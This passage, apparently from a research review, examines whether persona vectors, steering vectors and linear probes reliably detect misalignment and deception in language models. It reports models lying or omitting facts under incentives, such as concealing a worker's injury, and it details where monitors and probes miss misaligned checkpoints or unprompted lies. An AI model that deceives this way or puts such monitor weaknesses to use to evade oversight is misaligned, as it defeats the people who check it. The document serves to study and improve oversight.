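These results depended heavily on calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated the monitor without any harmful-advice or extreme-sports data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. Rewording the instructions used to make the vectors also increased misses. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased them, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the originals, and the share of dangerous checkpoints missed at the same alarm threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

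### A common direction from bad to good

Four of the traits are favorable (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility), and Nghiem and colleagues treat the other three as unfavorable. The table shows the average cosines within and between these groups.

| Model | Two favorable traits | Two unfavorable traits | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.34 |
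| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 |

A single shared direction running from bad to good would produce this pattern. If every favorable vector has a component of g along it, every unfavorable vector has a component of −g, and the vectors share nothing else, then two vectors from the same group have a cosine of g² and two from different groups have a cosine of −g². In Llama, all three average cosines have a magnitude of about 0.35, so g is about 0.59. If fine-tuning moves the model 10 units toward the bad end, the four favorable scores each fall by 5.9 and the three unfavorable scores each rise by 5.9. The developer's charts would then show changes in seven traits, although the model had changed in only one way. This explanation fits Qwen less well, because its unfavorable vectors have almost no similarity to one another on average.

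Unlike the method part in the earlier trait-plus-method model, this component lowers some cosines and raises others. It could still come from the prompts. One instruction used as the opposite of power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so some of the opposition between the power-seeking and corrigibility vectors was already in the instructions.

Fine-tuning moved the models along a direction of this kind. Across 48 calibration runs, a single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven score changes. Along it, all four favorable scores fall and all three unfavorable scores rise. Overlap between the vectors inflates the 78.6% figure, and correcting for it gives 56.9%. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced each run's movement with a random one of the same length, a single direction still accounted for up to 54.5% of the variation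 in 95% of trials. But the overlap doesn't explain the whole result, because the models' raw activations, before any projection onto traits, also moved along one main direction more than chance would predict.

In Llama and Gemma, the direction in which the scores moved was also a poor sign of danger. Training on harmless math problems moved the seven scores in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but less far. A long run on harmless data could therefore look like a short run on harmful data.

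### Whether the seven scores measure seven traits

Together, the vectors contain more than a general response to training. Nghiem and colleagues made seven other vectors for qualities such as verbosity, humor and warmth, and a monitor based on those missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The original vectors also contain more than the common direction, since a monitor using only that direction missed 18.9%. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the common direction but gave misaligned answers at rates of 4.0% and 29.2%, and their seven-trait profiles differed.

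There is much less evidence that each vector measures the trait it is named after. With the honesty vector alone, the monitor missed six of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, compared with four when it used all seven vectors. The other vectors were therefore nearly redundant for detection, though honesty may have done especially well because two of the three held-out datasets consisted of bad advice. The most useful traits also differed between models. Rankings of the traits by importance had a median correlation of only 0.04, and the best sets of three for Llama, Mistral and Qwen had no trait in common. Rankings would be this unstable if the vectors overlapped, because the remaining vectors would capture most of the information in any one that was removed. The rankings could also differ because the models went wrong in different ways.

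Nghiem and colleagues collected data that could help settle this. They wrote 140 further test prompts, 20 for each trait, and had an LLM judge grade the answers with a separate rubric for each trait. They averaged all 140 grades into one safety score, and the misalignment rate that their monitor predicted correlated at 0.91 with the drop in that score. This is good evidence that the monitor measures general misalignment. To test the individual vectors, they could correlate each vector's score with the grades for its own 20 prompts and with the grades for the other 120. If the honesty vector tracked power-seeking answers as well as it tracked dishonest ones, it would fail as a measure of honesty, even though it is excellent at detecting misalignment in general.

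### The main feature of a misaligned model

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, looked for the direction of change without choosing any traits in advance. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions to reconstruct the activations of two models, in this case one model before and after fine-tuning. Most entries correspond to things that both models represent, so they changed the crosscoder's training to make some entries account for the differences.

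For Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, adding one entry to the original model's activations made that model give misaligned answers, and subtracting the same entry from the fine-tuned model's activations made its answers less misaligned. The texts that activated this entry most included sexual role-play and manipulation as well as cryptocurrency speculation, so it covered a broader range of content than the training data.

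This feature had the highest cosines in the dictionary with persona vectors made by prompting, but they were only 0.171 for a toxic persona and 0.175 for a refusal persona. Chance is unlikely to explain them, since the largest of 18,000 random cosines in this model would be about 0.07. Still, 97% of the feature's squared length is perpendicular to each persona vector. The two cosines are also nearly equal, which is odd because a direction that makes a model more harmful should resemble a toxic persona more than a refusing one. The small overlap may instead come from something the two persona vectors share, such as the effect of being told to play a part.

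Kassem and colleagues note that earlier researchers found cosines approaching 0.4. They suggest that their feature combines several kinds of misalignment that the earlier features kept separate, which is arithmetically plausible. Suppose a broad feature combines k narrow features equally, all perpendicular to one another. If one narrow feature has a cosine of 0.4 with a persona vector and the others have a cosine of zero, the broad feature's cosine is 0.4/√k, which is 0.17 when k is between five and six. In a larger dictionary that Kassem and colleagues trained, the behavior did split into about six related features. Calculating the cosine for each of them would test the explanation directly. Even a cosine of 0.4 would leave 84% of the feature's squared length unexplained.

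A cosine of 0.17 means that moving 10 units along the feature raises the persona score by 1.7. A monitor can detect this rise by averaging over enough prompts to remove most of the noise. False alarms are a greater problem, because harmless training could produce the same rise by moving the model a similar distance in another direction. That would fit the many false alarms from Nghiem and colleagues' single "evil" vector. But the cosines come from one model and one dataset, so the match may be a coincidence.

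### Harmful behavior and self-description

Weckauff and colleagues compared two directions inside the same fine-tuned models, one for harmful behavior and one for how the model describes itself. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each of six harmful datasets. Each model answered 350 questions, rated itself on scales such as aligned to misaligned, and chose which of two descriptions of an AI system it resembled more. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

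| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Choice of description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or extreme-sports advice | 87% to 93% | Misaligned in 96% to 100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | Aligned in every trial |
| Security advice | 97% | Aligned in every trial |
| Legal advice | 92% | Aligned in every trial |

The last three models also usually judged their own harmful answers to be the less likely ones. When shown one of its harmful answers beside a harmless alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own as more likely only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split between datasets, but the difference was smaller.

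In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. They conclude that the model encodes the two independently. The finding is evidence against a single malicious character that accounts for both what a misaligned model does and what it says about itself. The directions were nearly perpendicular even in the three models whose self-descriptions matched their behavior, so a developer could not have used the cosine to identify which models described themselves accurately. The two directions came from very different tasks, answering questions about sensitive subjects and filling in rating scales, and this difference in format may have lowered the cosine.

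The result matters for persona vectors because they are made from instructions that usually tell the model what kind of assistant it is. A persona vector might therefore lie closer to the direction for self-description than to the direction for harmful behavior. If so, it could miss models that behave badly while describing themselves as aligned. A simple test would be to measure the vector's cosine similarity with both directions.

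### Extracted vectors and trained shifts

Researchers can also train a vector directly to produce a behavior and compare it with one extracted from prompts. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) did this for nine behaviors in 18 models. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the activations at every token, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

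The shift is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning had mostly the same effect on every input. Gröger and colleagues also trained the models with LoRA, a common method that learns a small set of additional weights. When they replaced LoRA's effect on each input with its average over all inputs, the models kept 86% of the improvement on the nine behaviors.

They compared the shift with three kinds of extracted vector: a difference in means, the main direction of variation among the same differences, and a vector taken from examples placed in the prompt. They tried each kind at one layer and at every layer, and used the best of the six versions. In the first four rows of the table, 0 is the unmodified model's level. The last two rows give the share of exactly correct answers.

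| Behavior | Trained shift | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate speech | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Three rules, such as repeating the input | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| A letter cipher and a lookup table | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The extracted vectors matched the shift only for bullet points. For French, pirate speech and the grumpy critic, they left the model at about its usual level or slightly below. Choosing the best version on the test questions favored the extracted vectors. The first four behaviors were scored by overlap with a reference answer, which may have favored the shift because it had been trained on 400 examples. But the gap also appeared when an LLM judge scored the answers. On AxBench, a set of 500 concepts for steering Gemma-2-2B, the shift scored 0.867 out of 2 and the best extracted vector scored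 0.207.

A vector can steer a model badly and still measure a behavior well, so poor steering does not prove that the extracted vectors fail to represent French or pirate speech. Suppose French and English texts differ on average by 0.1 in one number of the activation and by 2 in another, and both numbers vary normally within each language with a standard deviation of 1. If only the first number affects which language the model writes, the vector (1, 0) can steer the model into French but detects French text with an AUROC of 0.53. The vector (0, 1) detects French text with an AUROC of 0.92 but has no effect on the output.

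The trained shift had much the same problem as the first of these vectors. It was poor at detecting the AxBench concepts. Training with a higher learning rate raised its steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered its detection AUROC from 0.607 to 0.571. Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness showed a similar trade-off.

A vector can also point mostly in the right direction and still steer badly. At the strength used in training, rotating a trait's shift 44° toward a random direction (cosine 0.72 with the original) halved its effect. Rotating it toward another trait's shift halved the effect at only 26° (cosine 0.90). An extracted vector that includes some of another trait could therefore steer much less effectively while its score still rose as the model learned the behavior.

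For monitoring, the important number is the cosine between the extracted vector and the direction of training, which can't be determined by comparing steering effects. A cosine of 1 is not a realistic target. The average direction of the LoRA changes had a cosine of only 0.53 with the shift trained for the same behavior, and shifts trained for the same behavior from different random seeds had cosines ranging from 0.13 in one model to 0.91 in another. If separate training runs can produce a behavior through such different directions, a vector might match the direction of one run but not another, and Kassem and colleagues' cosine of 0.17 is hard to interpret without a second fine-tuned model for comparison.

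### Traits that a model will not act out

All these comparisons require a prompted vector, and the standard procedure does not always produce one. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to make persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general character, therapy, teaching and work as an agent. An LLM judge scored how strongly each model showed each trait with and without steering, on a scale from 0 to 100.

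gpt-oss-20b had no vector for "evil" because the model refused to write the evil answers from which the ordinary answers would be subtracted. Zeng and colleagues labeled another six combinations of trait and model "intractable", five of them in gpt-oss-20b, but they also used that label for traits where steering had little effect. A vector can steer poorly and still measure a trait well, so those six did not necessarily lack a vector.

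In about half of the combinations, by contrast, the model already scored at least 70 without steering, and steering raised its score little. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were in this group for both models. When a model shows a trait by default, telling it to show the trait may hardly change its answers. Most of the contrast then comes from the instruction to suppress the trait, and the vector may largely reflect how the model follows that instruction.

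Prompts that tell a model to act out a trait therefore work only for traits the model will act out, and the range of these traits differs between models. Steering could amplify 16 of the 19 general character traits in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Safety training makes a model less likely to act out the traits a developer would most want to monitor. Wu and Tang's sentence pairs avoid this problem because the model only reads them, but the resulting vector contains no information about how the model itself would behave. Nghiem and colleagues' procedure also always produces a vector, because it records activations before the model answers, but it doesn't check whether the model would have followed or refused the instruction.

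## Deception on instruction and deception without instruction

Many models will deceive when told to, and some also deceive without being told to when they have a reason. Researchers can make a deception vector from each kind of deception and compare the two. Josiah Luikham did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. The experiment directly tests convergent validity because the trait and the model stay the same while the elicitation method changes.

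### An instruction or an incentive

In both settings, the system prompt described a job and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. Because the prompt contained the correct answer, a false answer is unlikely to be due to ignorance.

In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate (assert something false) or to omit (leave out something relevant). In one example, a delivery vehicle had needed remote help to finish its route, and the prompt told the model to fabricate when asked whether the vehicle had finished autonomously. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one example, the model compiled a factory's safety logs, and reporting a worker's injury would bring heavy fines.

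The labels came from the instruction when there was one and from an LLM judge otherwise. Luikham kept the judged answers in which one type of deception clearly dominated, along with a matching set of honest answers. Without instruction, the model omitted far more than it fabricated, averaging 49.7 for omission and 6.2 for fabrication on a 100-point scale.

### How far the vectors agree

The table shows the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous vectors at layer 35 of 80. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.011.

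| Activations taken from | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Response tokens | 0.519 | 0.435 |
| Last prompt token | 0.052 | 0.008 |

The response-token vectors clearly have something in common, although 73% of each fabrication vector's squared length and 81% of each omission vector's is perpendicular to its counterpart. Both cosines rose when Luikham removed the direction that separates the two settings, so a general difference between the settings had been hiding some of the agreement.

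At the last prompt token, the model has already processed the instruction, so the instructed vector can reflect only that. The spontaneous prompts contain an incentive whether or not the model goes on to lie, and a probe at that token could barely predict whether it would, with an AUROC of 0.604.

Luikham gives no cosine between fabrication and omission within a single setting, so the discriminant half of the test is missing. If the two instructed vectors had a cosine of 0.8, the setting would shape a vector more than the type of deception does. The closest substitute is a probe trained on spontaneous answers to classify them as honest, fabricating or omitting. It correctly identified all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions, so some difference between the types carries over. But a probe needs only a small, consistent difference, so it could succeed even if the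 two vectors had a cosine of 0.9. Comparing vectors for an unrelated trait, such as formality, across the two settings would also help show how much of the 0.5 is specific to deception.

### Detection works better in one direction

The next table gives results for probes that separate only honest from deceptive answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive answers the probe labels deceptive and the share of honest answers it labels honest.

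| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The small gap between the last two rows comes almost entirely from missed lies. Averaged over three random seeds, the instructed probe missed 18% of spontaneous deceptions and the spontaneous probe missed 9%. Both raised false alarms on about 4% of honest answers.

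The 0.893 score is also a best case. Luikham obtained it by training the probe at the last prompt token and applying it to response tokens at layer 35. The same kind of probe scored 0.500, no better than guessing, at layers 20 and 25, and 0.638 at layer 30. Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored at least 0.82 on instructed answers at all five layers tested. A developer with no examples of spontaneous lies could not tell that layer 35 was the one to use.

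The three-way probe did much worse. After training on instructed answers, it correctly classified 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications, 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, and 99.5% of honest answers. It probably classified most of the lies as honest. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because the judge tended to treat fabrication and omission as mutually exclusive even when an answer contained both. The judge's labels matched Luikham's hand ratings of 120 answers 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

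### Steering mostly reverses the order

Luikham also steered the model with each vector, after scaling them all to the same length. The table shows the judge's average deception scores for vectors taken from the last prompt token, which steered best.

| Prompt | Aim of steering | No steering | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only | Less fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
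| Incentive only | More fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive only | Less omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Incentive only | More omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to deceive | Less fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to be honest | More fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to deceive | Less omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Told to be honest | More omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

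The instructed vector did better in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions were for omission under an incentive, the kind of spontaneous deception this model usually commits.

The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so Luikham looked separately at the cases where it did. Subtracting the instructed vector made 97% of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous vector made 86% honest. These percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29, a difference of three scenarios. Random vectors made 35% honest, which suggests that many of these fabrications were easy to disrupt.

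The vectors in this table come from the token where the two settings had almost no similarity, at least at layer 35 (the steering used layers 19 to 32). The vectors from response tokens were more similar to each other but steered worse. Subtracting the response-token vector for spontaneous deception at the same strength raised fabrication from 6.2 to 20.4, when it should have lowered it, and increased perplexity on ordinary text about ninefold.

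Other studies also found the gap between detecting and steering that Sadeghi and Becker reported. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied whether a small model recognizes invented places and people. A probe separated real from invented names perfectly, but steering with the difference in means made the model fabricate more. Two directions in the study each detected invented names almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was only 0.11. A low cosine between vectors for instructed and spontaneous deception therefore doesn't prove that they would disagree as detectors. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the average cosines between probes for human values and the vectors that steered the same values were at most 0.037 in magnitude.

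Nearly perpendicular vectors can also steer the same behavior. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares vectors from instructions about risk with vectors from a model's own risky choices. Removing the component each set shared with the other left 92% of the steering effect. Removing twelve directions tied to shortcuts, such as cues about quantity, left 74% of the effect for vectors from the model's own choices but only 32% for vectors from instructions. If deception works similarly, much of the steering effect of a vector from instructions to deceive might come from cues that are absent when a model lies unprompted.

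Vectors from uninstructed deception can steer a model strongly. Glover's newsletter article *Caught and Corrected* describes a direction made by letting a model choose whether to deceive and having an LLM grade the result. Steering with it raised the rate of honest answers from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, even though the model had instructions to keep deceiving.

### Why the two settings differ

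Luikham suggests that instructed deception is "more explicit and loud" in the model's activations. Suppose that honest answers average 0 along a deception direction, spontaneous lies average 2 and instructed lies average 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on instructed lies would have its threshold halfway between the honest and instructed averages, at 3, and would catch only 16% of spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies would have its threshold at 1 and would catch nearly every instructed lie. This example reproduces the asymmetry and the pattern of missed lies.

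But it can't be the whole explanation, because both probes in this example use the same direction and would therefore have the same AUROC on spontaneous lies, about 0.92. In the experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.918 when the probe was trained on instructed lies instead of spontaneous ones. The instructed probe must have learned a somewhat different direction, perhaps one that includes obedience to the instruction.

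There is independent evidence that instructed lies are more conspicuous. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in 112 cases, such as a disputed refund. It scored a model for deception only if the model had first stated correctly, in a neutral test, what the customer was owed. The agents then had either a business incentive to deny it or an explicit instruction to lie. In most models, the instruction substantially raised the rate of lying, and instructed lies combined more kinds of falsehood than spontaneous ones. With only an incentive, some models rarely lied while others lied in several domains, so the cosines measured in one Llama model may not hold for other models.

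Probes can also rely on text that reveals the behavior. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, filtering out such text, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points in tests on sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Luikham's other explanation is that mistakes in the judge's labels for spontaneous answers may have stopped the probe from relying on features specific to the setting. However, random mistakes usually make a probe worse. It seems more likely that the judge helped by labeling answers by their content. The spontaneous prompts all contained an incentive, so the probe had to find the difference in the answers. Having the judge relabel the instructed answers would show whether the labeling mistakes matter.

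GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios for both settings, and nobody has checked how realistic they are. A prompt that states a fact and immediately gives a reason to hide it may itself produce an unusually obvious form of spontaneous deception. In real use, the incentive to deceive could be spread over a long conversation, and the gap between instructed and spontaneous deception could be wider.

### Persona directions tested on ten datasets

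Despite these problems, detectors made from written prompts have done well on some realistic tests. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on contrasting instructions or simple role-play. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging.

In a broader test, Mahadik and Skapars (2026, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*) had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist. They averaged the activations for each character and applied principal component analysis to the averages, which finds the main directions of variation without using labels. The first direction separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. The same method, applied to a set of flatterers and critics,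 gave an axis for sycophancy.

These directions worked on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets without further training, though better on some than on others. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes using only each answer's projections onto the first three persona directions. These probes usually did better than probes trained on full activations when tested on new datasets, but they sometimes did worse on held-out answers from their own training dataset. This would be expected if the persona directions leave out cues specific to one dataset.

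This is good evidence that acting out a role brings out something present in many datasets, but weaker evidence about unprompted behavior. At least two of the five deception datasets also prompt the behavior, one through role-playing and one through instructions to deceive. The gain also may not depend on personas. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* projected activations onto a few ordinary principal components of the training data, and the resulting probes did nearly as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Mahadik and Skapars compared their method with random directions and with principal components of each dataset, but components chosen for how well they transfer would be a stronger baseline.

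Mahadik and Skapars also merged the two traits into one axis, using 13 harmful characters and 12 harmless ones. Probes built on this axis transferred better between deception and sycophancy, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. They count this transfer as a success, which it is for a general alarm, but a probe that also recognizes sycophancy lacks discriminant validity as a measure of deception.

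A merged direction inevitably involves some loss of this kind, because a fall in deception can hide a rise in sycophancy, just as agreement and praise can offset each other in a mixed sycophancy vector. The second or third direction might still separate the traits, but a probe can learn to tell harmful answers from harmless ones without separating them. Mahadik and Skapars did not test whether their probes could distinguish deceptive answers from sycophantic ones. Such a test would need examples of honest flattery and unflattering lies, since many sycophantic answers also hide something from the user.

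Using one probe for all types of deception may work less well than using a different probe for each. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a universal probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type afterward would have improved it by 0.108.

### Lies in the model's own words

The examples used to train a lie detector can differ in who wrote them, as well as in whether the deception was instructed or spontaneous. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of authorship separately in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their detector is a linear probe that flags suspicious answers for careful review before a developer uses them in training. They first trained the probe on truthful and deceptive answers written by people or other models. They then replaced these with answers from the model under study and used an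 LLM judge to check which were deceptive.

The highest AUC came from using outside text for both training and testing, possibly because those answers were shorter and cleaner. Mixing outside text with the model's own text caused false alarms. A detector trained on outside text flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama at its most sensitive settings. In the 70-billion-parameter model, training on the model's own text and testing on outside text also caused many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a detector for a model's own answers should be trained on the model's own answers. However, they prepared the activations differently for the two kinds of detector, so the text may not account for the entire difference.

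Hollinsworth and colleagues still got most of the model's own lies by adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to the prompt. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test answers from the smaller model, and 122 of the 2,928 from the larger one, came without such an instruction. For these uninstructed lies, the table shows how often the detector scored the lie above a truthful answer to the same question.

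| Detector trained on | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text by others | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| The model's own text | 0.61 | 0.72 |

For prompted lies, the same figure was between 0.90 and 1.00. At its working threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's. The overall AUCs were still 0.94 and 0.98 because prompted lies made up more than nine-tenths of the total.

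Hollinsworth and colleagues do not see this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the unprompted lies were subtle and some barely qualify as lies. In one, the model used nearly the same words as the truthful answer to tell a religious leader that bombs disguised as religious artifacts had passed through its checkpoint. As a rough calculation, suppose the detector ranks genuine lies correctly 95% of the time and ranks mislabeled ones at chance. About half of the labels would have to be wrong to produce the 0.72, and more than 90% to produce the 0.53. Mislabeling could account for much of the weakness of the larger model's own-text detector, but hardly for the near-total failure of the detector trained on outside text.

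These results are much worse than the AUROC of 0.918 for Luikham's instructed probe on spontaneous deception. Luikham asked short factual questions, kept only clear cases and reported the result from the best combination of layer and token. Hollinsworth and colleagues read a single token at the middle layer, after long answers that often mixed disclosure with evasion. Testing Luikham's probes on the discarded borderline answers would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

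A detector trained on unprompted lies may also fail on new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected models' own lies in 12 settings, most of which used pressure or temptation, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike on the surface, such as two in which the model pretended to lack an ability. These detectors are fine-tuned classifiers rather than vectors, so they could have learned more complicated rules than a probe can, but they still seem to have learned what each setting looked like.

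## How far the wording of the instruction decides a deception probe's accuracy

A developer who trains a deception probe on instructions must choose the wording of the instruction, the sentences the model reads, the layer and the tokens. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, measured how much each choice affects accuracy. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model from 2024, and found that the choice of instruction affected accuracy far more than the other choices did. They later published the work at the ICML conference as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

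### The same sentence under two instructions

One default instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. After each instruction, the researchers insert the same factual sentence as the model's answer. They then train the probe, a logistic regression, to predict from the model's activations which instruction preceded the sentence. They leave out the sentence's last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

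The model writes nothing during training, so the probe gets no examples of the model choosing to lie. Because the same sentence is used with both instructions, the only systematic difference is how the instruction affects the model's processing of it. The test data are more realistic, consisting of ten sets of Gemma's own answers. These include examples of deliberate underperformance and five sets from MASK, a benchmark that gives models reasons to lie.

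Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 pairs of instructions for the project. Sixteen pairs target types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as white lies, bluffing and forgery. Seven are controls for behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking or protecting privacy. The other 34 express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. One is "Always tell the truth" paired with "Always tell lies", while others describe an identity or a job, or repeat the same sentence several times.

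### Dividing up the variance

Analysis of variance splits the differences in a set of results among the choices that produced them. Suppose a researcher tries two instructions at two layers and gets these AUCs:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Instruction B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The four results average 0.72, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.0416. If each result is replaced by the average for its instruction, the squared distances add up to 0.0400, so the instruction explains 96% of the variance and the layer explains the other 4%.

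Natarajan and colleagues did the same with four choices:

| Choice | Options | Variance in AUC explained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | Not specified | 70.6% |
| Layer | 20, 25 or 31 | 2.7% |
| Training sentences | 12 sets | 2.5% |
| Tokens | 5 rules | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | | 23.6% |

These percentages are shares of the variance in accuracy between probes, not of accuracy itself. The public summary of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* is therefore misleading when it attributes "70% of the detector's performance" to the instructions. Variance also exaggerates the contrast between instruction and layer because it squares the differences. The instruction's share was 26 times the layer's, but changing the instruction typically shifted AUC only about five times as much as changing the layer (√(70.6/2.7)).

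One of the 12 sets of training sentences contained only the chat's formatting tokens, with no sentences. If the researchers used all the sets equally often, the 2.5% share implies that this set's average AUC was within about 0.6 standard deviations of the average for the others. A probe can apparently learn most of what it needs from the instruction alone.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive and not the content of a statement. The claim about content is well supported, but the design makes that result nearly inevitable, because each sentence appears on both sides of the contrast and its content mostly cancels. The results don't show that the probes detect intent, because changing the instruction would also matter much more than changing the sentences if the probes detected a theatrical tone or obedience to a strange request.

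### What the 70.6% includes

The share depends on the options the researchers tried. All three layers came from a fairly narrow range of Gemma's 42, and including very early layers would probably have raised the layer's share. Adding a few very poor instructions would also raise the instruction's share.

The seven controls could have had this effect, since there is little reason to expect a probe trained on an instruction to joke to detect lies. The paper does not specify which pairs it analyzed or whether they included the controls. If the controls produced half of the instruction's share, removing them would subtract 35.3 points from both that share and the total, and the instruction's share would become 35.3/64.7, or about 55%.

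Testing every combination of 57 pairs, 12 sets of sentences, five token rules and three layers would have taken 10,260 probes, so the 2,000 probes must be either a sample of the combinations or a fuller test of fewer pairs. Natarajan and colleagues give the analysis as their reason for concentrating on instructions, so they may have written the pairs for specific types of deception afterward. The 70.6% would then mostly reflect phrasing. If the analysis included those pairs, part of the 70.6% could reflect real differences between kinds of deception, because instructions to bluff and to forge evidence differ in more than wording.

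The accuracy figures in the analysis came from only 150 answers, 50 from each of three test sets. In two of the sets, the model was told to deceive or to convince the user of something, and the third was a fictional scenario with an incentive to lie. None of the answers came from MASK, where the default instruction did worst. Because every probe was tested on the same 150 answers, an instruction that happened to suit them would have scored well at every layer, and the analysis would have counted some luck as an effect of the instruction.

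Finally, the analysis covers only accuracy, and vectors that perform about equally well can point in very different directions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for Llama 2 7B from the same questions in seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. The vectors steered about equally well on average, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low cosines, because repeats of one format with a similar number of examples had cosines above 0.99. In an analysis of variance on those steering results, the format would have accounted for a small share of the variance, although it changed the vectors a great deal.

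### The effect of wording alone

Natarajan and colleagues do not report an accuracy for each of the 34 general phrasings, which could have given a direct estimate of the effect of wording. The closest figure is for the best single instruction, chosen without the taxonomy, which raised the average AUC across the ten test sets by 0.032 over the default. This shows how much a developer might gain by looking for a better phrasing, but it doesn't measure the harm from a bad one.

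Other experiments isolated the effect of wording better. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, for example, missed more of the dangerous checkpoints when the trait instructions were paraphrased. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a different kind of probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about its previous message. They tried three wordings of the question, asking whether the model had lied, been honest or given a truthful answer. Median balanced accuracy across 30 models was 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, respectively.

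Wording made more difference within individual models than the medians show. The gap between the best and worst wording averaged about 0.05 and reached 0.13 in Gemma 2 9B, the model that Natarajan and colleagues used. Some of that may be chance variation between training runs. Still, a change of wording that has little effect on average can have a large effect in the model a developer wants to monitor.

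A probe's performance can vary even more on wordings it wasn't trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained to recognize four wordings of an instruction to deceive and tested on a fifth. Their scores ranged from 0.404 to 1.000, depending on the wording and the layer.

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of deception type, researchers could write five phrasings for each of the 16 types and run the analysis on all 80 pairs. Differences between phrasings of the same type would measure the effect of wording alone, and the effect of type would be any difference between types beyond what the phrasings would produce by chance.

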